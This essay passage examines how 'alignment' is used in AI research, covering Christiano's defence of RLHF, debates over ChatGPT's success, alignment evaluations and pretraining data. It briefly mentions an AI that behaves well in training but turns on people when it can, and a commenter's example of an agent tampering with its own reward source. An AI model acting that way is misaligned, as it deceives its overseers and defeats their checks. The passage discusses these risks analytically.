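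Christiano's defence starts from a view he had held since 2015 about the simplest plausible way to align an AI. People, perhaps with help from other AI systems, would rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and the AI would then be trained towards highly rated actions. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well in training but turn on people when it has the chance. But before 2017 most of the researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more ordinary reasons, so they took little interest in these deeper difficulties. Christiano wanted to show that the basic method worked, so that people would have something to improve. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, rely on the same techniques.

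Critics objected that RLHF makes AI more useful, which brings in money and speeds up progress towards dangerous systems. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. A commenter, Oliver, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He believed RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as an investment of around $10 billion.

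The argument soon returned to text-davinci-002. Christiano thought the difference between its supervised training and the RLHF in text-davinci-003 was modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users, many people could easily try it, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected SFT on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Other commenters agreed that comparing the two models was the obvious test, but pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the pretraining data or made other improvements. Oliver later cited Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot for Bing, as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was "economically unviable". He relied on another forum member's guess about how Sydney had been trained, and the same sort of evidence had already misled people about text-davinci-002.

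Part of the disagreement was about scale. Oliver had in mind total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023, of which $10 billion is 2–5%. Christiano said he was probably happy to accept an increase of that size, and guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently does make a difference, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. Some critics also feared that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models not to do things that look bad, and some bad things look fine. Christiano thought the chance to study realistic failures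 outweighed this risk, and noted that researchers can still train models without RLHF.

Christiano conceded to his critics that he did not think "improving or studying RLHF is automatically 'alignment'", and wrote that such research needs an argument that it helps with important failures. His examples of work that would qualify include training AI systems to give correct answers where people cannot easily check them, and fixing cases in which a model seems able to identify what people want but does something else. He also wanted researchers to create small-scale versions of dangerous behaviour to study it.

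A commenter objected to that last example. A developer might train an agent that learns to tamper with the source of its own reward, then stop the behaviour by penalising the agent whenever tampering is within easy reach. The commenter argued that a more capable system might assemble the means of tampering from many innocent discoveries, so this fix would not apply to it. Even research aimed directly at an alignment failure may therefore not help with the failures that matter most.

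Christiano's standard is better than classifying work by its method, because the same algorithm can serve very different ends. A company that used RLHF to make a café's chatbot more talkative would only be improving a product. Christiano's standard also differs from that of Ouyang and colleagues, who had asked whether the researchers were trying to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems. For Christiano, good intentions would not be enough if the work did not address a real alignment problem.

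The same work can be both "alignment research" and "product improvement". OpenAI implied that InstructGPT was both when it described the model as the first time its alignment research "has been applied to our product". Whether the work was worth the acceleration it caused is a factual question about its effects, which can't be settled by choosing a label.

### Tests of the finished model

Developers also use "alignment" for a property they test. In Askell and colleagues' "alignment evaluations", models chose between better and worse responses in a small set of examples about helpfulness, honesty and harm. The researchers also had people talk to two models and choose the response they preferred. Neither test requires a particular kind of training, so the researchers could apply both to a base model with a prompt. The prompt included no example of an assistant refusing a dangerous request,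 but the models often avoided harmful behaviour, which someone who knew only their training history would not have predicted.

OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT illustrate the opposite mistake of assuming that a model must have improved because it went through alignment training. According to a footnote in the announcement, InstructGPT did not significantly reduce sexual, violent or similarly harmful content, because GPT-3 produced it at an equally low rate. The training therefore had little to correct in these respects, at least on the prompts that customers sent. To make its service safe, OpenAI also reviewed customers' applications before they went live, filtered unsafe outputs and monitored for misuse.

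Leike's "time-to-deployment tax" combines a process with a test. It measures the time until developers have a "sufficiently aligned model", and the steps he lists end with human evaluations, after SFT and reinforcement learning. If the model does badly in those evaluations, the tax keeps increasing even though every training step is complete.

### Alignment work in pretraining

Alignment work can include work on pretraining data, so "alignment" is not just another name for post-training. In a January 2022 announcement, OpenAI listed filtering the pretraining dataset among several other ways to reduce harmful outputs, and said it was exploring these ideas "in our ongoing alignment research". Filtering removes documents before the model learns from them, so a model pretrained on the filtered data would still be a base model, though its developers would have chosen the data partly to make it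 less harmful.

OpenAI found that mixing pretraining data into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning reduced the performance loss more than strengthening the KL penalty did, so the "alignment procedure" included pretraining data.

The name "preference model pre-training", from Askell and colleagues, makes the boundary between pretraining and alignment even harder to follow. It refers to an extra training stage for the model that scores responses, after ordinary pretraining and before that model learns from human comparisons made for the purpose. The researchers used public data that already contained judgements of quality, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that others had quickly reverted as vandalism. After this stage, the scoring model needed fewer new human comparisons. The technique is alignment research despite its name, though it does not directly change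 the assistant.

These examples complicate comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version, because researchers often treat the difference as the effect of alignment. If the developer has already filtered the pretraining data for harm, or added examples of helpful answers to it, the base model already has some of that effect and the measured difference will be too small. The difference can also be too large, because it includes whatever mathematics and coding the model learned in post-training.

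### Rewriting "we use an aligned model"

Suppose that in the spring of 2022 a researcher used text-davinci-002 to test whether language models would write fake café reviews, and wrote in her paper, "We use an aligned model." Her readers might have concluded that the model had been through RLHF, that it shared their values, or that it had passed a safety test, and they could not have told from that sentence which she meant.

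She could have started by replacing "aligned" with the training method. OpenAI had not yet described the method, so the accurate wording would have been "text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained on human feedback by a method it has not yet published". This is less satisfying than "an RLHF model", but it was true, and the footnote in OpenAI's announcement supported it. Once OpenAI had published its index, she could have been more specific.

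Next she would need to say what the training was meant to achieve. Labellers had picked out responses of high overall quality, which is a much narrower target than human values and does not imply that the model would refuse to deceive a café's customers. Finally, she would need a result on the behaviour she cared about. With invented numbers for the test, the revised passage might read:

> We use text-davinci-002, which OpenAI fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that its labellers gave the top score for overall quality. When we asked it for 100 fake reviews, it wrote 88 and refused 12.

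Leaving out the word "aligned" loses no information. Readers who think a model should refuse all such requests can see that this one did not, and those who think it should do whatever the user asks can object to the 12 refusals.

The shorter sentence can still be the better choice. The revised passage is about eight times as long, and its added detail would not matter in a paper about, for example, how quickly people type their questions to a chatbot. Developers often do not publish their methods, so a demand for precision may encourage authors to guess. Some wrongly wrote that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF, when it would have been correct to call the model "aligned" in Jurafsky and Martin's sense, which includes instruction tuning. Askell and colleagues thought that a very broad definition of alignment would make measurement easier, because it encourages people to challenge a model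 in many different ways. Barbero and colleagues needed a name that covers data developers use both before and during post-training.

So the loose usage does little harm in a paper that defines it once and draws no conclusion that depends on it. It would not have been safe in the essay on mode collapse, which was about the effects of a particular kind of training, because its author needed to know which kind the model had received.
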